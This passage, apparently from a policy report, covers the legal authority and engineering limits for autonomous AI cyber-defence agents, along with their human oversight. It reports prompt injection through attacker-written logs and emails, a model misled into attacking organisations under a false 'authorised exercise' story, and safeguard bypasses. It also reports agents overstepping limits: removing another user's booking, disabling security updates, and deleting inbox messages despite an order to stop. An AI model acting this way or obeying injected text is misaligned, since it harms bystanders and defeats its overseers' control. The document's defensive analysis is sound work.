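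This permission may not last. Congress passed the 2015 law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. A short extension later that year revived it until 30 January 2026, and the next extended it to the end of September without changing its substance (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). A stopgap funding bill then moved the end date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing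 law through defense authorization*).

If the 2015 law lapses, a company may still isolate its own laptops, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes only unauthorised acts. But it would lose the express permission that overrides other statutes, which matters most for actions that intercept communications. A company that bases its agent's authority on the 2015 law alone is relying on a statute that Congress has been renewing for only months at a time.

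The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets much the same boundary. An act on a computer is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on the act, or has consent from someone who is. Section 3 makes an unauthorised act a crime if the person knows it is unauthorised and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. A company that knows its agent sometimes strays onto other people's machines, and runs it anyway, would struggle to deny recklessness. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Such a defence would protect someone who finds a flaw in a stranger's server, but would not entitle anyone to repair it.

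Japan has gone further, but only for the state. In May 2025 its parliament passed active cyber defence legislation, which takes effect in stages up to 2027. The legislation lets designated police officers enter and neutralise servers used in serious attacks, and lets the Self-Defense Forces do so in cases that the prime minister judges to need them. Although it was written to speed up the response, an independent commission must normally approve an operation beforehand. The officers may report afterwards if there is no time. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The legislation requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report incidents but gives them no power to enter anyone's server.

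### How the FBI got permission to delete malware

American courts have authorised the FBI several times to change private computers without asking their owners. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* describes this as common practice. The 2024 PlugX operation is a useful example because the affidavit for the last of its nine warrants sets out each step.

PlugX let hackers working for the Chinese government browse and steal files on infected Windows computers. It spread on USB sticks. Each infected computer regularly contacted a control server, and all copies of this variant used the same internet address to reach it. French police had gained access to that server. The malware had a built-in "self-delete" command, so whoever controlled the server could make every copy that contacted it delete itself.

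Sekoia, a French security company, had identified this possibility and could have used it. According to SecurityWeek, it instead gave its data to national cyber-response teams and police forces and left the decision to them because of the legal implications. Sekoia also had a more thorough method, which would have loaded new code onto the computer to clean connected USB sticks. heise online's *Botnet Plug-X* reports that Sekoia called this method "highly intrusive" and warned of legal difficulties. The FBI apparently used the simpler command, which removed the malware from the computer but did not clean infected USB sticks.

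The FBI first had to show that a judge could authorise the search. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows one warrant to cover computers in five or more judicial districts if someone has damaged them without authorisation. The FBI had seen at least 45,000 US internet addresses contact the server since September 2023. It tested the command and swore that the command affected no legitimate files or functions and sent back no content.

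The agent then defined the targets and the action. The warrant covered only US-based computers infected with this variant, which would identify themselves by contacting the server and answering a request for their address. It allowed five operations:

1. delete the files that PlugX had created;
2. delete the registry keys that started it with the computer;
3. create a temporary script for removing the program;
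4. stop the program;
5. run the script, which deleted the program, its folder and finally the script itself.

The warrant did not allow the FBI to copy the owner's content or make any other changes to the computer. The FBI could act at any hour, because nobody could predict when a computer would call in, but it had to apply again after 14 days. It received the first warrant on 28 August 2024, and the last one expired on 3 January 2025. Each day during that period, it counted how many computers had received the command.

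In the court papers, the FBI also asked to delay notifying the owners until 11 January 2025, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. Afterwards it informed owners through their internet providers and published a general notice. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

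The warrants contain nearly everything an authority limit needs, including closed lists of targets and actions, a test beforehand, an expiry date, a running count and notice to the people affected. Someone outside the operation also had to approve it nine times. But the judge had only the FBI's assurance that the command was safe, and the owners could not object until the operation was over.

The model transfers less well to an agent that chooses its own methods. The FBI could list five operations because the command always did the same thing. An agent told to remove the malware by whatever means looked best would be hard to describe in those terms, and a careful judge would probably refuse to try. If courts ever authorise agents to do this work, the most plausible arrangement is for the agent to find the targets and for officials to set the command beforehand.

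In April 2026 the FBI went further with Operation Masquerade, which changed the settings of home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. The hackers had redirected the routers' address look-ups to their own servers to steal passwords. The FBI's commands collected evidence, restored legitimate look-ups and blocked the hackers' way in. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI did this on thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge. Changing a working device's settings is riskier than removing malware from it, and the safeguards were somewhat stronger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* credits MIT Lincoln Laboratory with helping to test the operation, and notes that owners could undo the changes with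 the router's reset button.

### What AI and weapons rules leave out

The best-known rules on autonomy mostly don't apply to autonomous cyber defence. Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the 2023 version explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as the original did in 2012. In 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, gave a reason for treating cyber differently. He said the department would delegate authority to machines only where events outpace human reactions, and named cyber and electronic warfare as examples.

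The exclusion grants no authority to act, so military cyber operations still need orders, and the law of armed conflict still governs them in war. A supplier who advertises a cyber-defence agent as compliant with Directive 3000.09 is citing a policy that does not cover the product.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the output too readily, override it and stop the system. The duty applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

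Recital 55 excludes most cyber-defence agents from that group, because it says components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" are not safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent that only isolates office computers at a water company fits this description. If the company also lets the agent close valves to keep the supply safe, it no longer serves only cybersecurity and may well be high-risk. The recital guides interpretation of the act but is not itself binding.

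Even then, nobody has to comply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for such infrastructure systems from August 2026. Until that date, a European water company that gives an agent control of its valves has no duty under Article 14, though safety law and network-security law still bind it. Article 14 governs how people must supervise the agent, and does not give the company any right to access someone else's machines.

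### When the machine is in another country

A warrant from an American judge does not make an act lawful in France, and a remote agent may not have identified which country it is acting in. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous cyber capabilities. Governments apply general international law to them but disagree about one of its basic points.

France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate even if it breaks no other rule. France's 2019 position is especially strict and treats a state's unauthorised entry into French systems as a possible breach. The British government has held since 2018 that no such separate rule exists for cyberspace. For operations below the level of force, it mainly considers whether one state has unlawfully intervened in another's affairs, which generally requires coercion. If a foreign government's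 AI agent quietly deleted malware from a server in Lyon, France could call this a violation of its sovereignty, but Britain probably would not. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known expert study of the subject, also treats sovereignty as a rule. It mentions that software agents can act autonomously but does not work out the legal consequences.

A state needs a legal justification for its response to a cyberattack only if the response would otherwise be unlawful. It may then claim that the response was a countermeasure, meant to make another state stop its own wrongdoing, but it must show that the other state is legally responsible for the attack. An AI agent may trace an attack to a server, but it cannot establish from network traffic alone whether the people using the server act for a government. Attackers also disguise their origin, so an automatic response could hit a country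 that had nothing to do with the attack.

The plea of necessity avoids this problem because it does not depend on who is to blame, and Japan's government has pointed to it as a possible basis for neutralising foreign servers. But the plea is narrow. It requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, no other way to avert it, and no serious harm to the other country's essential interests. Armed self-defence is narrower still, since it requires an attack with effects on the scale of a conventional one. Whether these conditions are met depends on politics and context, so a government that lets an agent decide has little idea what it has authorised.

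A state is accountable for the actions of any cyber agent it deploys. In 2019 the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. They were talking about physical weapons, but there seems little reason to treat a cyber agent differently.

Consent is the simplest answer, and the international PlugX clean-up depended on it. Each participating country logged in to a portal, looked at the infections on its own territory and chose which networks to disinfect, so nobody had to settle the argument about sovereignty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses, and that involving police and judicial authorities was crucial to keeping it lawful.

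### Cyber Shield and its owners

Britain's Cyber Shield would put agents in many organisations under one national plan, so it has to deal with the limits of authority from the start. According to Conventus Law, the NCSC envisions agents working under the control and authority of their owners, inside and outside government, and collaborating across organisational boundaries.

The safest reading is that an agent may share information with other organisations but may act only on its own organisation's machines. For example, a bank's agent that discovers a malicious address can pass it to a hospital's agent, which can then block the address on the hospital's network because the hospital has allowed it to do so.

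Some of the planned functions fit this reading less well. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes agents that could run national-level operations on behalf of the UK or work under individual organisations, within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. These three may disagree. For example, a regulator may want every utility to block a certain network at once when one utility depends on it for maintenance. An owner has little control if it cannot refuse, but one utility's refusal may leave the others exposed. The plan needs a rule for who decides in such cases before the agents go live, and if the government wants the power to overrule an owner, it should ask Parliament for it.

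The programme is still a long way from that point. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes six functions it would need, ranging from automated scanning of British networks, which partly exists, to fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities, which does not. The NCSC plans to test first with defenders in government and critical sectors. It has set no timeline and acknowledges "significant delivery challenges".

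The practitioners Computer Weekly interviewed welcomed the aim but doubted much of the rest. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to prevent most of the organisations that matter from defending themselves at machine speed, and thinks some public bodies may be unable to afford it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive wants to know who will deal with the findings of a national vulnerability scanner. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, says break-ins usually result from weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration, which an agent searching for technical flaws may not flag. Pete Luban of AttackIQ thinks the main obstacle is getting government and industry to share intelligence that others will trust and act on, a view Infosecurity Magazine also reported.

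Luban's doubt is most directly relevant to authority. An owner who lets an agent act on other organisations' warnings gives those organisations some influence over the owner's network. One false or forged warning could then lead hundreds of agents to block the same harmless service, and each agent would be acting lawfully.

### Whether private defenders should act outside their own networks

Some companies and politicians want to let private defenders pursue attackers beyond their own systems, often called "hack back". Their best argument is that waiting for the authorities takes too long. The FBI's affidavit records traffic to the PlugX server from September 2023, but the first US warrant came almost a year later, and infected computers meanwhile stayed open to theft. Security companies often see an attack before the police do, and some have better tools. An AI agent could disable a control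 server within minutes of finding it, perhaps before the operator had moved to another. Supporters also argue that current law protects an attacker's rented server about as well as anyone else's.

Republican and Democratic members of the US House tried to change this with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, first in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have given companies a defence against prosecution if they left their own network to identify or disrupt an attacker, provided they first notified the FBI. It would not have allowed them to destroy other people's data or cause physical injury.

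One objection to letting a company's agent disable outside machines is that they may belong to other victims. PlugX, Sality and the Russian router network all ran on devices whose owners did not know about it, so even perfect tracing would have led a company to these victims. Tracing is also imperfect, and an attacker who knows that the agent retaliates can forge evidence to choose its target. If the agent acted on 500 outside machines a day and identified 99 per cent of them correctly, it would still disrupt five uninvolved owners daily, none of whom would know whom to call. Disabling a server may also destroy evidence or warn suspects during an investigation, which is what the FBI feared when it delayed notice. And permission from Congress would not protect an American company from prosecution in the country where the server stood.

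The need for speed is seldom a good reason to enter an attacker's server, because a company can nearly always stop an attack within seconds on its own systems, by dropping the connection or isolating the machine under attack. Entering the server helps mainly to protect other victims, recover stolen data or prevent the next attack. These aims are valuable, but there is usually time to ask someone with authority first. Stolen data is the hardest exception because the thief can copy it again within minutes, though once that happens, deleting one copy may achieve little.

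The Sality operation shows that a private company's skills can be useful without a general right to counter-attack. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike worked with the Justice Department, the FBI and foreign police to divert infected computers' traffic away from the criminals, which the department calls a peer-to-peer sinkhole operation. American agencies seized web domains in the United States, police in three European countries acted against others, and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation helped to find and notify victims. The department's announcement does not give the legal basis for CrowdStrike's part. If governments want more operations like this, they should publish that basis, as they did with the PlugX warrants, so that other companies know the limits of what they may do.

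The evidence supports keeping private agents off other people's machines and helping those with legal authority act faster. An agent can assemble the logs, identify the hosting company and send it a report within a minute. The hosting company can then shut down the rented server used in the attack under its contract with the customer, often without a court order. If the attack is traced to a household that is unaware of it, the agent can pass the IP address to the internet provider or the police and block it in the meantime.

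## Building the limits into the system

Once an organisation has decided what its agent may do, and has confirmed its legal authority to allow those actions, it still has to make every other action impossible, or at least slow and visible. For example, it needs a firewall to block the agent from logging in to a supplier's server, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prevent the connection.

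### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write an instruction such as "Never isolate a production server" into its prompt, the text that sets its task. The agent will usually comply. But if its account has permission to isolate production servers, nothing outside the model prevents it from doing so when it misreads the instruction or gives more weight to something else it has read. The instruction can also be lost during long tasks, when the software compresses older text to make room for new text. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC warns that important constraints may disappear this way, and advises repeating critical instructions and not relying on prompting alone.

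An agent can also do harm that no instruction covered. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. A booking system that let each account change only its own bookings would have prevented the removal even if nobody had thought to tell the assistant to leave other customers alone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the directorate's joint guidance with its partners, gives an example closer to cyber defence, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause restarts.

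A limit on an agent is effective only if it holds whatever the model produces. A reviewer can identify such limits by supposing that an attacker chooses every request the agent makes for an hour, and working out what the attacker still could not do.

### An agent that reads the attacker's text

That supposition is plausible for a defensive agent, because its job is to read material that attackers can write. Logs record file names and web addresses that an intruder chose. Attackers write phishing emails in full, and a comment in a piece of code may come from anyone who contributed to it. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) explains that language models process text both as information and as possible instructions. A sentence hidden in a document can therefore change what the agent does, which is called prompt injection. The joint guidance describes a phishing email that is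 written for the agent monitoring the mailbox and persuades it to download malware.

Organisations can filter incoming text for such instructions and mark which sources the agent should trust. The guidance recommends both, but only as partial mitigations. A filter that looks for commands would have missed the cover stories in Canale's experiments, which contained no commands and only gave a plausible account of an attack as routine maintenance. A security agent also cannot avoid hostile text the way an office assistant might, because that text is often the evidence it has to examine.

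The security researcher Simon Willison calls the combination of three abilities in an agent the "lethal trifecta": reading sensitive information, taking in untrusted material and sending messages outside the organisation. A defensive agent can hardly work without the first two, but its owner can restrict the third. An agent that can contact only a short list of outside addresses may still be tricked into reading a file of passwords, but it will have trouble sending the file out.

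In an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, attackers got a commercial model to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues more generally from this case that safeguards inside a model have the same blind spots as the model, so the binding check on its authority belongs outside it, where an adversary's arguments cannot affect the check. The article concerns military systems, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a company's security agent, which reads more hostile text than most systems do.

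Permissions can stop a deceived agent from taking forbidden actions, but they cannot make it respond to a break-in that an attacker has tricked it into ignoring, because doing nothing violates no permission. Some alerts must therefore reach a person or trigger a fixed rule, whatever the agent concludes about them.

### One server, control by control

Suppose a company runs its online shop on 20 servers. A load balancer spreads visitors across them, so the shop can lose one or two without customers noticing. At two in the morning, the agent finds one of the servers sending data to an unfamiliar address and proposes to isolate it. The company lets the agent do this without a person's approval because the other 19 servers can keep the shop running. It would require approval if the shop ran on a single server.

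Under the joint guidance, which the Five Eyes agencies released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), the company would have to justify even that. The guidance states that organisations should restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval first. One shop server out of twenty probably counts as low-risk, but the customer order database does not. Organisations should also put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

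The agent should have its own account for requesting that the server be isolated. If it uses an administrator's account, staff cannot tell from the logs whether the agent or the administrator acted, and they cannot disable the agent without locking out the administrator. The agent's account should be able to isolate and reconnect shop servers but not to delete them, read their customer data or change anyone's permissions, including its own. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and, where possible, having a proxy add them to each request so that the agent never sees them. For this isolation, the company could issue a permission that covers one server and expires after ten minutes, so that a thief could not use it after that.

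The guidance gives the example of an organisation that, to reduce friction, gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and reviews the permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. Narrow permissions would have contained that attack, but they wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed to isolate any shop server from isolating the wrong one. Permissions that expire after ten minutes also give little protection if the service that issues them grants every request automatically.

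A separate policy check can examine the request itself. This program runs on a machine the agent cannot log in to and compares each request with rules the agent cannot edit. The guidance calls for a central check of every request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent relies on it. Here the check might confirm that the target is a shop server, that no maintenance is under way and that a second detector has also raised an alert. It should use the company's records, not the agent's description of the case, because a deceived agent would pass on false information.

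The guidance also suggests using a second AI agent to check new tasks against policy. This agent may well notice a strange request that no rule covers. But text that fooled one model may fool another, so a second agent makes sense only as an addition to the fixed rules.

Oktenli recommends that a system abort a high-stakes action if authorisation does not arrive in time. That default is clearly right for a missile but less clearly right for containment, where not acting leaves an intruder connected. A refusal or timeout during containment should therefore alert a person.

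Policy checks can also fail for more mundane reasons. If the company's records wrongly list the order database as a shop server, the check will approve isolating it. The code that enforces the rules can also contain a mistake. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how a bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat let the assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, although customers had set up rules to prevent it. A check that evaluates one request at a time also misses harm that builds up over several, which is another of Oktenli's concerns. Isolating the spare login server may be fine, for example, but not if the main one is already offline. The check has to take into account what the agent has already done.

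The company can use caps for some of this counting. The earlier example of five laptops an hour limited only the rate, which is not enough for servers. At two isolations an hour, an agent that starts at nine in the evening can have all twenty shop servers offline by seven the next morning. The company therefore also needs to limit the share of machines out of service at once, say to 10 per cent, or two of the twenty. It still needs the rate limit, because otherwise an agent could isolate and reconnect the same two servers hundreds of times an hour.

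The company must also choose what the percentage refers to. Ten per cent of all 400 servers is 40, which would let the agent take down the entire shop. Applying the limit to each service separately protects the shop. It also prevents the agent from isolating either of a pair of login servers, because ten per cent of two is less than one machine. Several agents working on the same network have to share one count. The joint guidance recommends rate limits on the resources agents use but gives no figure for the share of machines an agent may affect, so each organisation has to work out how much of each service it can spare.

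A staged release means applying a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working normally. It cannot help when the agent isolates a single server. But suppose the agent also tries to add a firewall rule to all twenty shop servers to block the suspicious traffic. The company's software could apply the rule to one server, wait ten minutes, apply it to four more and then to the rest. If the rule accidentally blocks the payment processor too, then for ten minutes about one customer in twenty will be unable to pay, instead of all of them. However, the other nineteen servers remain exposed during the first wait. Staging also misses faults that appear after the wait ends, such as a rule that breaks a connection the shop uses only at the end of the month.

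Staging works only if something detects the fault. A health check should measure what the service is for, in this case completed purchases, because a server can run normally while customers are unable to buy anything. This check would detect a problem if the shop slowed down because the remaining nineteen servers were overloaded. It would probably miss that the isolated server was also the only one sending overnight orders to the warehouse, and nobody would discover that problem until the morning.

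When the check fails, software can reverse the change automatically. Network engineers have long used a simple version of this, in which a router returns to its old settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. Engineers who have locked themselves out can then get back in. The reversal has to run separately from the agent and over a connection that the isolation does not cut.

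Automatic reversal is risky for containment, however, because undoing a correct isolation reconnects the intruder. An attacker who knows about the health check could overload the shop to trigger the reversal. It is safer to reverse only part of the action, for example by letting the server answer customers again while still blocking connections it starts. Firewall rules and software updates are better candidates for full reversal. Some effects, such as orders lost while the server was offline, cannot be reversed.

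The last control is the emergency stop. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and Turner notes that this may take more than ending the agent's process. Staff may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. They should cancel requests still waiting in other tools and stop any further agents it has started. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that organisations should decide who can stop the agent before they deploy it. Stopping the agent should leave the isolated server isolated until a person has looked at it. Even a stop that works immediately doesn't undo actions the agent has already completed, and an agent can complete many before a person notices and reacts.

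### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security product, did more damage in one morning than most attackers ever do, and most of the controls described above were missing or did not work. Falcon's sensor watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious fault crashes the whole computer. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent its sensors a file containing two new detection rules.

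CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the crash happened because the definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, while the sensor supplied only 20. One of the new rules was the first to examine the twenty-first input. When the sensor looked for it, it read past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

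The CrowdStrike outage involved ordinary automation, not AI. The company's engineers wrote the rules and its software distributed them. CrowdStrike describes the rules as behavioural heuristics, separate from the AI models in the sensor. The outage is relevant to AI agents because a distribution system will spread an agent's mistake as fast as a person's.

CrowdStrike checked the file with a validation program, but that program was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it passed the new rules. Twelve automated test cases and four earlier releases of such rules had caused no trouble, because all of them accepted any value for the twenty-first input and the sensor never had to read it. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* acknowledges that the company released the file partly because it trusted the validator and those earlier successes. An agent's record needs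 to be checked for the same kind of gap, because three hundred successful laptop isolations are weak evidence about how its first isolation of a server will go.

The file also went to every customer at once. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed each time they started could not easily download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 per cent of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

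Staging the release would have greatly reduced the number of crashes, though it would not have prevented the fault. If the first stage had contained 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and with 0.1 per cent about 8,500. Each machine crashed as soon as Windows next sent the sensor a notification of the relevant kind, so even a short wait between stages would very likely have exposed the fault. The health check would have had to count any machine that stopped reporting as a failure, because a crashed computer does not report that it has crashed.

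CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because it uses these files to respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. It certifies each new version of the sensor through Microsoft's test programme, but it treats the rule files as configuration data, not code, so it can send them out between certifications. Anyone who sets limits for an agent should watch for the same gap, because a firewall rule is also configuration, and a limit that covers only "software changes" would let an agent change every firewall in the company.

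CrowdStrike has since corrected the count and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it. It now sends new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step and rolling the rules back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules.

CIO Dive reports that Microsoft also pledged, four months after the outage, to make security vendors release updates gradually. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), the company's programme for these vendors requires them to release updates in stages and monitor the results. Microsoft also announced a preview of Windows features that let security products run outside the kernel, where a similar fault would be much less likely to crash the computer. It now offers automatic remote repair for machines that fail to start.

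### When the model disappears

A defender can also lose access to the agent itself without a software fault or an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak use a recent case to argue that Europe depends too heavily on American models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

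The order was a letter to one company, Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, and that the government had never before extended export controls to AI models in this way. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, also lost access.

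Csernatoni and Pawlak's paper, published on 6 July, describes the order as still in force, but it had already ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Some American organisations had received approval on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again. The order directly affected defenders because Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic supplied to a small group of partners for defensive work.

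Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. The government had acted after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a company that had tested its agent on Fable 5 in early June could find in July that Opus 4.8 was making some of the agent's decisions. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but an agent running at night needs to record the notice and perhaps pause, because nobody will be watching.

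A contract with a second supplier helps, but less so if both suppliers answer to the same government. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan proposes a British-controlled platform that can switch between models and run open-source or domestic ones locally for the most sensitive work. A single company could sensibly keep a reserve model on its own hardware, where no supplier can withdraw it overnight. The reserve may be weaker than the model it replaces and classify the same alert differently, so the company should test it in advance and perhaps give it tighter caps.

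If no model is available, people have to take over, and they first need working access. Analysts should have their own accounts on the firewall and the isolation tool. If only the agent's proxy holds the passwords, a failure of the proxy locks everyone out. Analysts also need a current list, stored outside the agent, of everything the agent has changed and how to undo it. When the model becomes unavailable, the agent may, for example, have isolated eleven laptops and applied a firewall rule to five of twenty servers, and whoever takes over has to decide whether to finish or reverse these changes.

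When the agent is switched off, analysts may be unable to handle all of its work. If it handled 1,000 alerts a day and a person needs five minutes for each, the work would take about 83 hours, or more than ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. A company with three analysts can deal with 288 alerts a day and should decide beforehand which ones. Fixed playbooks can take over some of the simplest actions, such as blocking addresses on a vetted list, if someone has kept them up to date. The analysts also need practice, because people who have only supervised an agent for a year may be slow at the work it did. Working without the agent for a day every few months would keep them in practice and show which passwords and lists are missing.

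Temporary measures need particular attention during a handover. While the agent is running, automatic expiry is a useful safeguard because a wrong block does not last. Once the agent stops, nobody renews the correct blocks, and the blocked addresses become reachable again as each block expires. The list of changes should therefore show when each block expires, earliest first.

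## Keeping human oversight meaningful at machine speed

Permissions, caps and policy checks still leave some decisions to people, such as whether to isolate the login server or reconnect a laptop. Giving such a decision to an analyst makes the system safer only if the analyst can recognise a bad request and stop it in time, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough information to judge the action, enough time to use it, the skill to understand it and the power to change what happens. If one of these is missing, the other three don't help much.

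The agent might request approval at two in the morning to isolate one of the online shop's twenty servers. A prompt that shows only the server's name and two buttons gives the analyst no reason to refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, reports that most approval prompts in products now in use are similarly sparse, showing a raw command on a single line.

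A reviewer can see the exact command an agent wants to run and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents, gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A useful prompt would show the analyst what the evidence is, who would lose service and how long the last reversal took. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. Like the policy check, the prompt should take these facts from the company's own records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

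Reviewers may have the facts but lack the skill to use them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, cites ProPublica's 2025 reporting on Microsoft's "digital escorts". These were staff in the United States who entered changes to US government cloud systems for the more skilled engineers in China who maintained them, often without understanding the changes.

Reviewers may also lack the power to stop an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had noticed the mistake, but nothing outside the agent enforced her order. Reviewers also need options between approving an action and rejecting it. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's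 Bedrock Agents can hand control back to an operator, who may change the details of an action before it runs. With that option, the analyst at the shop could block only the server's outgoing connections and let it keep serving customers.

### When the person steps in

If an action requires prior approval and nobody responds, it does not go ahead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that prompts state this clearly. This default is better suited to actions that would do lasting harm if wrong than to containment.

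With a veto period, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects within, say, five minutes. In the earlier login server example, an attack did $600,000 of damage over an hour. If an approval request goes unanswered for that hour, the company loses the full amount, while a five-minute veto period limits the loss to about $50,000. But if nobody reads the notice, the agent acts without oversight after a delay, so the notice has to reach someone on duty, and the system should record whether that person opened it.

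Live supervision, with a human on the loop, suits laptop isolation because staff can undo it in minutes. The time to undo a mistaken isolation includes the time to notice it. If nobody notices for forty minutes, the employee loses forty minutes of work, even if reconnecting the laptop takes only seconds.

People can only review actions that take milliseconds, such as isolating part of a substation's network, after they happen. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept that this oversight means reconstructing the actions from records. They also propose that an autonomous action should lapse after a set time unless a person renews it, which gives the reviewer some influence over the outcome but cannot undo harm that is already permanent.

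| Form of oversight | If nobody responds | Where it suits | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | Nothing happens | Rare actions that are slow or impossible to undo, such as shutting down a production server | A long queue, or approval by habit |
| Short veto period | The agent acts when the period ends | Costly but reversible actions during a fast attack, such as isolating the login server at night | Nobody reads the notice |
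| Live supervision with reversal | The action stands | Frequent actions that staff can undo in minutes, such as isolating a laptop | More actions than one person can follow |
| Later review | The action stands until it expires or someone finds the mistake | Very fast, cheap actions, such as blocking an outside address | Permanent harm |

### How the NCSC matches oversight to consequences

The NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 4 August, the agency had already called for continuous oversight, after incidents in tests of advanced models on the open internet, the UK Defence Journal reported.

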